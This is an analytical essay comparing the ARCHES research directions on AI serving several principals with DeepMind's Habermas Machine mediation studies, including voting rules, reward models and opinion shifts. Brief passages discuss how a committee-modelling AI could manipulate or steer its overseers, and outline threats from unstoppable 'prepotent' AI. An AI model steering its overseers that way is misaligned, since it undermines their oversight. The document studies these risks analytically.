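# AI Systems for Group Deliberation and Disagreement, Measured against the ARCHES Research Directions of 2020

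## What the ARCHES report asked for, and why

AI systems for group deliberation either help people decide something together or predict what they will decide. One kind drafts a statement that a divided group can endorse. Another imitates the members of a committee to forecast its vote. Others, some of them only proposed so far, help people who disagree about a fact find out who is right, or search for a plan they can all accept while still disagreeing. Much of this work is done for everyday reasons, such as improving public consultation or economic forecasts.

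Critch and Krueger (2020) wanted such systems to help prevent human extinction. Their report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examines how each of twenty-nine technical research directions might improve or worsen humanity's chances of survival. Three of the directions concern groups: modelling how a committee deliberates, moderating disagreements about facts, and resolving disagreements about plans. The reasoning is that rivals who can share oversight of one powerful AI system have less reason to race each other to build their own, and less opportunity to act alone in ways that risk everyone's safety.

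Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, wrote ARCHES with David Krueger, who worked at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. The document is more than a hundred pages long and does not argue that extinction is likely. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch said he hoped readers would spend time thinking through the possibility, whether they put the risk at 1% or at 30%. He also preferred to call the document a survey of research areas rather than a plan, because a plan would have to consider what other people are neglecting and what industry will solve by itself.

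### Prepotent AI and delegation

Critch and Krueger are concerned with AI systems they call *prepotent*. Deploying such a system would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if all its members agreed. A system might become prepotent by doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, by copying itself too fast for anyone to respond, or by persuading nations to give up their resources. They compare the copying route to a virus, which can destroy a large organism without being more intelligent than its host. They avoid starting from the more familiar notion of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, because a system could threaten human survival without all of those abilities.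 The arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also seem to them to depend on it behaving roughly like a rational agent.

Prepotence is dangerous because humans need particular air, water, temperatures and food, while machines can work on the seabed or on Mars. Most ways of transforming the planet would make it uninhabitable for people, so an unstoppable transformation will probably end in human extinction unless it is handled with great care. Critch and Krueger do not say how much care would be enough, and they ask why anyone would build prepotent AI when they could instead build useful AI that people can still stop.

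Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as *delegation*, in which people hand a machine something they want done. They classify cases by the number of principals, then the number of AI systems. A principal is a person or institution on whose behalf a system acts (Critch and Krueger write "stakeholder"). In single/single delegation, one principal hands a task to one system. In multi/single delegation, several principals share one system, and in multi/multi delegation, several principals use several systems. A whole company can count as one principal if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one person, but they leave open when that holds.

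ARCHES holds that any kind of delegation to an AI system requires three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how the system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what to do. Control is being able to switch it off, repair it or take it apart if comprehension and instruction fail. The three directions about groups all belong to multi/single instruction, in which several people instruct one system. They concern how a divided group can give the system usable instructions, but none of them gives the group a way to stop it if that goes wrong. A neighbouring direction on control addresses this, and would have each principal control part of the system's operation.

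### Why one principal soon becomes several

Most technical safety research before 2020 dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger argue that this arrangement will not last long once the system is powerful. They call this the *multiplicity thesis*. Outsiders will want to own or control a system with that much influence. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, since they may never have discussed what to do if they unexpectedly succeeded. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other laboratories have a strong incentive to reproduce what they have seen.

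In the interview, Critch added that only a large team could win a development race, and that a large team would probably include members who object to using the result to take over the world. Some people instead conclude from the multiplicity thesis that the first developer should make its system strong enough to prevent all others. Critch granted that this is logically valid but called it politically crazy, since it is likely to alienate everyone whose cooperation the developer needs.

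An AI system ends up with several principals when outsiders want a share in it or when its creators quarrel. If these principals can work together, they become the system's overseers, able to jointly instruct, restrain or stop it. Otherwise, they have a reason to leave and build their own.

### The four objectives

Critch and Krueger set out four objectives for research on AI with several principals. The first is to make collaborative governance easier, where collaboration means exchanging reliable information and commitments. A committee drawn from several institutions should take fewer accidental risks, because it knows more than any one of them. It should also take fewer deliberate risks, because its decisions give more weight to aims all members share, such as survival, than to any single member's aims. Critch and Krueger also warn that collaborating institutions can entangle their operations,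 collude against the public, or fail together because they depend on each other.

The second objective is to avoid races by sharing control. In an unsafe race, two developers each hope to gain wealth or power by being first, and each moves effort from safety to speed, even though both may understand the danger. Haste makes a team more likely to misjudge how powerful its system is or whether people can survive it, or to guard it badly. A military group that is losing may deploy its system in desperation. Part of the pressure to race comes from the fear of having no say over how the technology is first used. A system that takes in the beliefs and values of several parties would relieve some of that pressure. Antitrust law complicates this approach, since competitors who share control of a product look much like a cartel.

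The third is what Critch and Krueger call reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking. In the interview, Critch gave the example of a committee in charge of a powerful research system. One member would accept some danger to the world for the sake of a cure for ageing, and another would accept it for space travel. Neither cares about the other's project, so they block each other, and the committee waits until it can pursue either one more safely. The members' separate appetites for risk average out, so their shared wish not to die has more influence on the decision.

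The argument holds only if members favour different risks. A committee whose members all fear the same outside rival could easily agree on the same gamble, and their preferences for risk would not average out. The argument also assumes that members cannot trade, but the two in Critch's example could agree to run both risks. Critch and Krueger warn of a different failure, in which each member of a larger group leaves the obvious danger for someone else to deal with. One remedy they suggest is to let any member of a diverse committee start a safe shutdown.

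The last objective concerns *existential safety systems*, organisations of people and machines that exist mainly to protect the public from dangers on that scale. Such an organisation might watch for factories that could easily produce a destructive technology, warn of coming conflicts between powerful states or companies, or order dangerous automated systems to shut down. Those powers would also make it an effective tool of oppression, so Critch and Krueger expect strong pressure to give many countries a share in governing it. They fear that nobody will build it if those countries cannot agree how.

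### Direction 22: modelling human committee deliberation

Each direction comes with a human comparison and a scenario. For Direction 22, the comparison is a good chief executive, who knows what each shareholder wants and how much stock each one holds, and can also guess how their opinions will shift once they talk. An AI system that serves a committee would similarly need to understand the discussion as well as the individual members. Appointing a spokesperson does not remove this need, because the system may have to understand the committee to understand what the spokesperson means.

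If the overseers give a short instruction and leave the details open, the system could fill them in by estimating what the committee would have decided in a much longer meeting. By itself, this saves time but has little to do with extinction. It becomes relevant to extinction when a member is thinking of leaving to build a competing system. Critch and Krueger suggest that it would help if the shared system could predict how the deliberations would go in that case. Overseers will stay only if the system serves them well enough, and each one who stays is one fewer competitor with a reason to cut corners. A model of how the committee accepts and rejects risks could also keep the system about as cautious as its overseers would be if they looked closely. Critch and Krueger think risk decisions may be easier to model than deliberation in general.

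ARCHES proposes fitting existing models of interacting agents to a committee's observed behaviour. But it also says this modelling may be unnecessary, since one can often serve a single person well without modelling their thoughts.

### Direction 23: moderating belief disagreements

Direction 23 is about disagreements over what is true or likely. ARCHES illustrates it with a person organising a workshop. Three invitees will come only if it takes place at a beautiful, secluded venue. Three others would enjoy the venue but wrongly believe that it is hard to reach, so the organiser mentions in the announcement that it is a short taxi ride from the airport. Two invitees also disagree about whether the date clashes with a private conference. The organiser does not know, and asks both to check with the people who run the conference. The disagreement about the date is more instructive for AI, because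 a moderator will often have no access to the answer and can only direct the parties to where they might find it.

The most concrete scenario in this part of ARCHES is about a potential race between two AI developers, each of which believes its own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. A third party that both trust helps them settle the question and agree in advance on who would probably win. They then merge their efforts, and the probable winner gets slightly more influence over the joint project. This avoids the race and the shortcuts it would have encouraged.

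Critch and Krueger do not explain why the favourite would settle for slightly more influence when it expects to win everything. It might settle if it feared that the race could end in catastrophe, or if it still doubted its lead, but the moderator's work would tend to remove that doubt. A developer that learns it is well ahead may have less reason to share than one that is unsure, so in this scenario a more accurate belief could work against cooperation unless the developer also fears catastrophe.

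Moderation could improve safety more directly within an existing committee. If it uncovers why overseers disagree, they are less likely to act on a mistake. The service might also detect that a conflict of interest is biasing an overseer's estimate of a risk, and then encourage that overseer to reconsider or recommend that they stay out of the decision. Critch and Krueger are encouraged by theorems on when ideal reasoners must come to agree, and by social scientists' experiments with moderated discussion among laypeople.

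### Direction 24: resolving planning disagreements

Direction 24 is for cases where moderation does not bring people closer, or where they disagree about values to begin with. For example, when a company's directors cannot agree on its priorities, the chief executive can still keep the company running by finding a plan that partly meets each director's concerns. Founders also prepare for disputes by adopting standard bylaws, which include terms on which a director can leave.

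This direction bears on races because an AI system that could find such plans would make the principals more likely to keep developing and running a shared system together. The subproblems include weighing the members' preferences, allowing for their different beliefs, and making sure that nobody regrets having told the system the truth. The direction is close to one of Critch's main research interests, which Critch calls "negotiable AI". In the interview, Critch imagined the United States, China and Russia negotiating the settings of an AI-run cybersecurity protocol before anyone switches it on. Critch said the system should have something like a set of knobs that the countries can turn until they are all satisfied. Critch acknowledged that the outcome might sometimes leave one of them unhappy, but counted it as a success if they were not fighting.

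Direction 24 is in tension with the argument about averaging out risks. In Critch's committee, safety came from deadlock between the member who wanted to cure ageing and the member who wanted space travel. A good planner could break that deadlock by finding a bargain in which each gets their project and the world carries both dangers. Critch and Krueger's third objective allows a group to take risks that are broadly agreeable, so they would not object to every such bargain. But a plan that every member of a group accepts can still endanger people outside the group.

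### How these differ from help for one person

Directions 22 to 24 are easy to confuse with Direction 4, AI-assisted deliberation, in which a system helps people reflect and reach decisions they would endorse on reflection. Critch and Krueger compare this help to that of a busy executive's staff and advisers. Direction 4 belongs to single/single comprehension, and it guards against someone overseeing a powerful system without understanding it well enough to see that it is dangerous. Directions 22 to 24 address people's inability to act together, which can be a problem even if each person understands the system perfectly well.

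The techniques still overlap. Critch and Krueger suggest that tools from Direction 4 could help automate the moderation of disagreements, and a chatbot that sharpens one person's reasoning can do the same for each side of a dispute in turn. The classification depends on whether the people interact with each other.

### The side effects they warned of

Critch and Krueger list possible harms for every direction, and manipulation recurs across these three. A system that can predict how a committee will deliberate can also steer it, and could do so without anyone intending it. Prediction is hard to separate from manipulation even in their own scenario, where a system foresees that a member may leave and the hope is that the member stays. Research on how beliefs change under discussion is "dual purpose" for the same reason, and they advise care in sharing it.

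Direction 22 in particular brings a loss of privacy, which conflicts directly with Direction 21. Direction 21 would let overseers talk privately, so that an overseer who suspects the system is dangerous can propose a shutdown without the system knowing.

The particular danger for moderation is groupthink, in which individuals' beliefs shift towards the prevailing view of their group. A service that puts agreement ahead of truth could lead an institution into a shared delusion. Critch and Krueger note that collaboration between institutions might reduce groupthink by exposing people to outside views, or worsen it if members start to see the institutions as one big group.

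ARCHES also gives a subtler warning, that success at Direction 24 could undermine Direction 23. People often find out what is true because they have to settle an argument before they can act. If a machine can find an acceptable plan without settling the argument, they lose that incentive, and their beliefs may slowly become less accurate. This would be a serious loss for overseers, who have to judge whether an AI system is safe. If the system is unsafe, a plan that suits all of their mistaken beliefs will not protect them.

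### Whether the work has to come first

Critch and Krueger present arguments for and against working on these problems before powerful AI systems exist. The optimistic argument for waiting is that people who have learned to make AI serve a single principal will manage the rest through ordinary politics. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage, and a community with no formal hierarchy has governed the internet's protocols by rough consensus.

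The pessimistic view is that technology can change faster than the people in charge of it can respond. On 6 May 2010 the trading algorithms of competing firms set off a sudden stock-market crash. In the First World War, generals sent armies against machine guns with outdated tactics. Critch and Krueger ask the reader to imagine that within ten years half of humanity could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, or pollution and power grabs might get out of control before anyone could respond. Critch and Krueger make the value judgement that it is wise to think through the technical problems of many principals and many systems before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers, but they decline to predict which view is right.

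Critch (2020) took a firmer position that November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scored ten existing fields on scales it describes as entirely subjective. The field closest to the three directions is computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn individual preferences or behaviour into group decisions. Critch gave it 7 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety and 7 for educational value. Its score for neglect fell from 7 in 2015 to 5 in 2020, with a forecast of 4 for 2030. Only interpretability and accountability scored higher for helpfulness, at 8 each, while preference learning, a staple of single/single research, got 1. Critch did not score mediating disputes or predicting committees separately.

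The argument depends on what Critch calls governance demands, the social and political pressures on companies to make their technology, for example, fair or not lethal to humanity. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the methods for meeting it are ten years away. Researchers who publish honest solutions early take that excuse away. Critch expected that companies able to align AI with individual users would sell it widely, and that society would then become too fast and too complicated for people to monitor. Algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account, under principles that society broadly accepts. Critch thought it would be a terrible idea to leave those principles for later AI systems to work out, because people would no longer be able to check the answers.

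In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that techniques for aligning AI with one person can also serve an organisation, and that AI systems acting for individuals can interact through markets and democracies as people do. The remaining work would then be to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at whatever helps to guide society. Christiano considered both very valuable but doubted that computer scientists working on social choice were the right people for either. Critch replied that giving every individual more power does not make a society healthier. If others cannot see that a system is fair and beneficial, they have something to fight over, and Critch thought that such fights raise the risk of extinction.

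Christiano's position is closer to that of ARCHES than it sounds, since he also mentioned AI that helps people negotiate and draft agreements as one good that alignment might bring, and Directions 23 and 24 describe much the same thing. ARCHES and Christiano differ over whether such AI will arrive without a dedicated effort or needs researchers who set out to build it. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, worried that fulfilling a demand for accountability is not good in itself, because many such demands are unjust or end up protecting established firms.

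### Three tests for later work

Critch and Krueger's scenarios are specific enough to test later systems against. Each research direction has a task for the system and a safety purpose, which is to make shared oversight workable and so reduce races and one-sided risks. A system can perform the task without serving the safety purpose.

The first test is whether the system performs the task. For Direction 22, its predictions should match what a real committee decides and, ideally, how the members reach that decision. For Direction 23, a disagreement about facts should shrink, or at least the parties should learn what it depends on. For Direction 24, people who still disagree should accept a common plan.

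The second test is whether the participants are overseers of a powerful AI system or people in a comparable position, with something real to lose and the option to leave. This criterion follows from the scenarios, in which the members are companies, states or their representatives, and the danger is that one of them leaves and competes. A paid volunteer who spends an hour discussing a question with strangers has no rival project to go back to, so their agreement is weak evidence about what would keep two AI developers cooperating.

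The third test is whether the result favours truth, continued cooperation or restraint. Agreement alone is not enough, because a group can agree on a falsehood or a reckless gamble. A result can also favour one of the three without the others, as when the favourite in a race learns how far ahead it is, so it matters which of them a study measured.

The tests do not depend on whether a system's makers had read ARCHES. Critch and Krueger expected that people would pursue many of the twenty-nine directions for unrelated reasons, and Critch said the same of most existing work on social choice. A mediator's resemblance to Direction 23 is therefore not enough to show that ARCHES influenced it. Showing that would require a citation or a statement from the people who built it. The mediator may still serve Critch and Krueger's purpose. A system that has worked only with strangers in an online study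 fails the second test, but by Critch's argument about governance demands, it could make it harder for a company to insist that shared oversight is technically infeasible.

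## How the Habermas Machine writes a statement a group will endorse

The Habermas Machine is a system of language models that reads the opinions of a small group and writes a *group statement* meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. Google DeepMind published it in 2024, and it is probably the best-known AI mediator. Much of its design comes from a system that many of the same researchers had built two years earlier.

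### The 2022 forerunner

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tried to train a language model to write statements that people who disagree would endorse, whereas developers usually train a model to please one typical user. They recruited about 3,200 UK residents in 746 groups and asked them political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits or renationalise the railways. Each member wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), used these opinions to write statements for the group. The members then rated their agreement with each statement and its quality on separate seven-point scales.

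The researchers used the quality ratings to pick well-written statements, then trained Chinchilla further on them (fine-tuning). They used the agreement ratings to train a second model, called a *reward model*, which scores how likely a person is to agree with a statement, given the question and that person's opinion. In the finished system, Chinchilla writes sixteen candidate statements, the reward model scores each one for each member, and a formula combines the members' scores into a group score. The group sees the candidate with the highest group score.

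Economists call such a formula a *social welfare function*. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them with a single setting, α, which controls how much the formula cares about inequality. If u₁ to uₙ are the members' scores, the group's number is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which they call utilitarian. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so they use the nth root of the product of the scores instead. Suppose one statement gets scores of 7, 7 and 1 from three members, and another gets 5, 4 and 4. The first statement wins on the average, 5 to 4.3, but the second wins on both the product and the lowest score.

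The choice of formula made little measurable difference in practice. Bakker and colleagues had the system pick statements by the average, the product or the lowest score, and tested the picks with real people. No formula did best on the measure it was meant to maximise. The only clear difference was that statements picked by the average pleased the least satisfied member more than statements picked by the lowest score, the formula meant to help that member. Bakker and colleagues think the average may already favour statements that dissenters can live with. If so, fairness may depend less on the formula than on the sixteen candidates it has to choose from.

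When Bakker and colleagues compared average agreement within each group, the full system beat Chinchilla working from a prompt alone more than 70% of the time. In one experiment, it won 80% of comparisons against a prompt with worked examples and 82% against a prompt without them. Even a fine-tuned model with only 1.4 billion parameters beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model about three times in four, although it was trained on data that the larger model helped produce. The full system's lead was smaller for unanimous agreement. On questions that had initially split the group, it produced a statement everyone supported in 41% of rounds, compared with 34% for the prompt without examples.

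A statement could also win approval by being sensible and bland, whatever the members had written. Bakker and colleagues tested for this by silently leaving one or two of five members' opinions out of the input. On the seven-point scale, excluded members rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower than included members did. Their ratings of quality did not reliably differ. The statements therefore did depend on whose opinions went in, but the gap in agreement was small. This suggests that a good part of a statement's appeal came from elsewhere, perhaps from good writing or from views that the included and excluded members happened to share.

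The system can also produce a "consensus" by copying one member's opinion, as it did in one of the paper's examples, which Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the questions that divided a group. Five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices, and one of them was firmly against it. The system's statement copied one supporter's opinion almost word for word, including the "I", with a new opening sentence.

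### From private opinions to a final vote

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, replaced the welfare function with an election and added a round of criticism. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. The group members never talk to each other, and the machine works like a mediator who meets each party privately before making a proposal.

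A group of up to five people works through three questions in about an hour. For each question, each member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla generates sixteen candidate statements from all the opinions. A *personalised reward model* with 1.4 billion parameters then predicts how each member would rank the sixteen, based on what that member wrote.

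The reward model learned from earlier participants' rankings, which Tessler and colleagues broke up into pairs. If a person ranked statement A above statement B, the model should give A the higher score for that person. The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Sorting the sixteen candidates by score gives a predicted ballot for each member. The machine counts the ballots by the Schulze method, a voting rule named after Markus Schulze, and keeps the winner.

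It repeats all this until it has four winners to show the group. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method again picks one. Each member then writes a private critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write new candidates, and holds new simulated elections among them. The members rank the revised statements that win, then choose between the best revised statement and the best original one.

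The later essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for changing from scores to rankings. Averaging scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. On a ranked ballot, someone who detests a statement can do no more than rank it last. Members could still manipulate the simulated ballots by misstating their opinions, because the machine infers the ballots from what they write. The essay acknowledges that the system assumes members are sincere, and calls for research on what happens when they are not.

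### One election by the Schulze method

Suppose the machine has three candidate statements for a group of seven. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of five at most, but seven makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Two members rank the statements A, B, C. Three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B.

The Schulze method begins by comparing the statements in pairs. A beats B by 4 votes to 3, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 2. Every statement loses to one of the others, so there is no obvious winner.

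To resolve the circle, the method uses paths. A path is a chain of victories from one statement to another, and its strength is the number of winning votes in its weakest victory. B lost to A directly, but B beat C with 5 votes and C beat A with 5 votes, so the path from B to A through C has a strength of 5. The only path from A to B is A's direct victory, which has a strength of 4.

| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back |
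|---|---|---|
| B and A | B to C to A: 5 | A to B: 4 |
| B and C | B to C: 5 | C to A to B: 4 |
| C and A | C to A: 5 | A to B to C: 4 |

B wins because it has the stronger path against both of its rivals, even though four of the seven members prefer A to B. Any winner here would go against some majority, and B goes against the smallest. Choosing A would have gone against the five members who prefer C to A, and choosing C would have gone against the five who prefer B to C.

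Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule with a property called *independence of clones*, which means that adding a near-copy of a candidate statement does not change the winner, except perhaps from a statement to its own near-copy. This is useful because a language model that writes sixteen statements from the same opinions is likely to produce near-copies. Many other rules lack this property. In a count of first choices, for example, two versions of the same statement can split their supporters and lose to a less popular rival.

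Rules that award points can fail in the opposite direction. If a first place is worth two points and a second place one, the example above ends with 8 points for B, 7 for C and 6 for A. Suppose a copy of C is added, and every member ranks it just below the original. With four statements, a first place is worth three points, and C beats B by 14 to 13, even though nobody has changed their mind. The Schulze method still picks B.

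### Whether the voting rule finds common ground

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a rule that respects majorities may be the wrong one for finding common ground. If the two members who ranked C first change their ranking to A, B, C, then four members rank the statements A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A. The Schulze method now chooses A, because A beats each of the others by 4 to 3. Three of the seven members get the statement they like least, even though everyone ranked B first or second.

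Chooi and colleagues would protect such minorities with the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition can block a statement when its share of the group and the share of alternatives that all its members prefer to that statement add up to more than 100%, so larger coalitions can block more easily. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. In the revised example, the three dissenters are 43% of the group and prefer two of the three alternatives, or 67%, to A. These shares add up to 110%, so the dissenters can block A. The whole group prefers B to C and can therefore block C, which leaves only B in the core. B is also the only statement in the core of the original seven-member election, so the Schulze method sometimes gives the same answer.

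They also object to independence of clones. A model might write a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and an insult to a minority the other time. If the members see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them as one candidate, and a slight majority that enjoys the insult can make it win. Under the veto core, even a small minority could block the insult, because they prefer almost everything else the model writes. Independence of clones also applies only when every voter ranks the copies next to each other, which often won't happen with paraphrases.

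Sixteen candidates may also be too few. Chooi and colleagues prove a bound that implies sixteen independent drafts will include one that passes a loosened version of the veto test about 19 times in 20. The loosening matters a lot in small groups. In a group of five, a lone member could block a statement only if they preferred about 99% of everything the model might write to it. The bound describes the worst case, so typical results could be much better.

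Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on statements and preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from the core, while models that wrote a compromise directly usually did well unless the researchers had tuned them badly to the population. These results show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in real groups. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that minorities in real groups influence the statements on average, which does not guarantee that any particular minority will.

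### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were not professionals, but they received some training and could earn a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's, up to about half their base pay. In each round, the others compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

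This is a modest lead over beginners. The comparison left out the critique phase, so it only tested first drafts. Both the human mediators and the machine might have done much better after reading the members' objections. Professional mediators also do much more than write. They can ask a party why it is making a demand, which the machine never does.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, even though Tessler and colleagues had tried to get the mediators to write more. People tended to rate longer statements more highly, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers controlled for length.

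The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. These raters found the machine's statements clearer, more logical, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, and thought they were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. There was no significant difference in the ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

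Speed may matter more in practice. The machine took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues emphasize saving time and possibly mediating for larger groups more than beating people at writing. Speed would help a committee of overseers less, because a handful of people with a great deal at stake can afford a good mediator.

### Which parts of the machine matter

Tessler and colleagues removed each component to measure its contribution, a procedure called *ablation*. The experiments involved three cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, and also tested the machine on topics missing from its training data. According to the 2026 essay, the simulated election (the reward model and the vote count) contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed.

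In Bakker and colleagues' 2022 analysis, by contrast, fine-tuning the model that wrote the drafts raised agreement more than choosing among the drafts did. The estimated effects were 0.40 for fine-tuning and 0.12 for choosing on familiar topics, and 0.35 and 0.26 on new ones. The two systems used different reward models and different ways of combining preferences, so both findings may be correct. Still, it would be unwise to conclude that AI mediation in general works because of elections.

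The quality of the reward model seems to matter. Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained model predicted members' preferences better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now well behind the best models, which might outperform the trained model. The 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues raises a problem that better models might not remove. If the reward model mispredicts the preferences of people who write in a non-standard dialect or struggle to put their views into words, their simulated ballots will be wrong, and counting the ballots fairly will not correct the error.

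The critique phase helped too. In the three cohorts, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. But they may have done so partly because they had worked on the revision by criticising the original, and people tend to value what they have worked for. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people in 50 groups write critiques, then rank revised statements that the machine had produced either with or without those critiques. Members preferred the statements that used the critiques, even after controlling for length. So part of the improvement came from the content of the critiques rather than the effort of writing them.

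### How much weight minorities get

To test whether the statements just repeated the majority's view, Tessler and colleagues converted every opinion and statement into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they also embedded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. They used a text's place along this line to measure its position on the proposal.

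They then treated the position of each group statement as a weighted average of the members' positions and estimated the weights. On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group and had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statement. Its weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statement. If the minority is at −1 and the majority at +1, the first statement is at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28, which is closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

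Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects in its critiques, and the revised statement then moves towards the minority's view. The groups preferred the revised statements, which suggests that this change did not simply please the minority at the majority's expense.

The measure is rough. A member's place on the line explained about 41% of the variation in how strongly members said they agreed or disagreed before the discussion. The measure also cannot distinguish a statement that gives the minority something it cares about from one that merely acknowledges its concerns in a subordinate clause. The two might sit at the same point on the line, but a member deciding whether to walk out would treat them very differently.

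### The machine as a model of a committee

Tessler and colleagues showed that the machine can write statements that small groups endorse. The research directions in ARCHES are related but different. The closest match is Direction 22, on modelling how a committee deliberates, because the machine predicts each member's ranking and works out what the group would choose. It does this well enough to be useful, but the reward model treats each person separately, so the prediction does not include members persuading each other, forming alliances or trading favours. The machine collects members' critiques of a draft instead of predicting their reactions. This may well be more reliable, but it does not help a system that has to act while its overseers are away.

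The Habermas Machine gives everyone one equal vote, whereas the chief executive in ARCHES keeps track of each shareholder's stake. Equal votes are right for citizens, but the founders of a joint AI project could have very different shares, and some might hold a veto. It would be easy to give members different numbers of ballots, and according to the 2026 essay, designers can alter the voting rule, for instance to amplify minorities. But nobody in these experiments had to agree on the shares, which could be the hardest part of a real negotiation.

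The machine also has no way to represent a member leaving. Its elections always produce a winner, and a member who strongly disagrees with every candidate statement must still rank them and cannot vote for "no statement". To anticipate the departures that worry Critch and Krueger, the machine would need to predict whether each member would prefer a statement to no agreement at all, and a ranking of statements does not show this. The seven-point endorsement ratings come closer to measuring it, but members face no consequences for giving a low rating on a question about taxes.

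The machine offers little for Direction 23, the moderation of disagreements about facts. It does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. The machine could in principle state exactly which factual question divides a group, which would help overseers who disagree about a risk. But the researchers trained it to write statements that groups endorse, and a group may endorse a claim that its members wrongly believe.

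The Habermas Machine comes closer to Direction 24, on plans that people can accept while they still disagree, because members may endorse a statement without giving up their own view. The 2026 essay describes common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe it. It treats the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject. A statement that "we" should enforce speed limits more strictly does not commit anyone to anything, whereas an agreement between AI developers would also have to settle who does what and what happens if someone breaks it.

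The participants were UK residents, mostly from a crowdsourcing platform, who were paid to discuss national politics with strangers. Their role was also very different from that of overseers. The experiments, which included a virtual citizens' assembly, measured members' endorsement of the statements and their positions on the issues before and after the sessions. They did not measure whether a group became more accurate, stayed together under pressure or took fewer risks.

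### The aims the researchers gave themselves

The 2022 paper, the main 2024 article in *Science* and the 2026 essay do not cite ARCHES. None of the three gives its purpose as preventing an AI race or sharing control of a powerful AI system.

The 2022 paper comes closest to the language of AI safety. Bakker and colleagues present their work as a form of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, and criticize earlier methods for assuming that everyone has the same preferences. Their stated goal is a tool that people can safely use to find agreement. They also warn that a persuasive system could become manipulative, and that someone might falsely present a statement as unanimous.

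By 2024 the aim was to improve democracy. Tessler and colleagues start from the problems with citizens' assemblies, which are expensive, hard to scale and liable to let some people be heard more than others. The possible uses they list include diplomatic negotiation, conflict resolution, jury deliberation and artistic collaboration.

The 2026 essay by Tessler and colleagues draws on AI safety research for a different purpose from that of ARCHES, which is to oversee the AI mediator itself. To help people check a statement that claims to represent a thousand opinions, they suggest splitting the thousand people into tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in stages so that people can inspect every step. They also suggest that states might use such a mediator to negotiate the text of international regulations. This is the closest any of these papers comes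 to Critch's picture of rival powers adjusting a shared system until all of them can accept it. Tessler and colleagues call this use more speculative than the others, and say that existing negotiating practices might still have to settle the details of higher-stakes agreements.

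## What AI mediation did to participants' opinions

People can endorse a group statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues also measured participants' opinions before and after they used the Habermas Machine. Opinions within groups moved closer together. This would help with Direction 23, the moderation of disagreements about facts, if people moved because they had learned something, but would be worrying if they moved because of pressure from the majority or the machine.

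### How far the groups converged

Each participant rated position statements such as "Taxes are too high" on a seven-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Tessler and colleagues turned the ratings into a *group agreement* index, the gap between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. If 80% agree and 20% disagree, the index is 60. An evenly split group scores 0 and a unanimous one scores 100. The index does not reflect how strongly people feel, so it stays the same when someone goes from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree".

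The index rose by about nine points in two of the three main cohorts and six in the third, or about eight on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the index by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five groups, with nobody else moving. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort and changed similarly in the other two.

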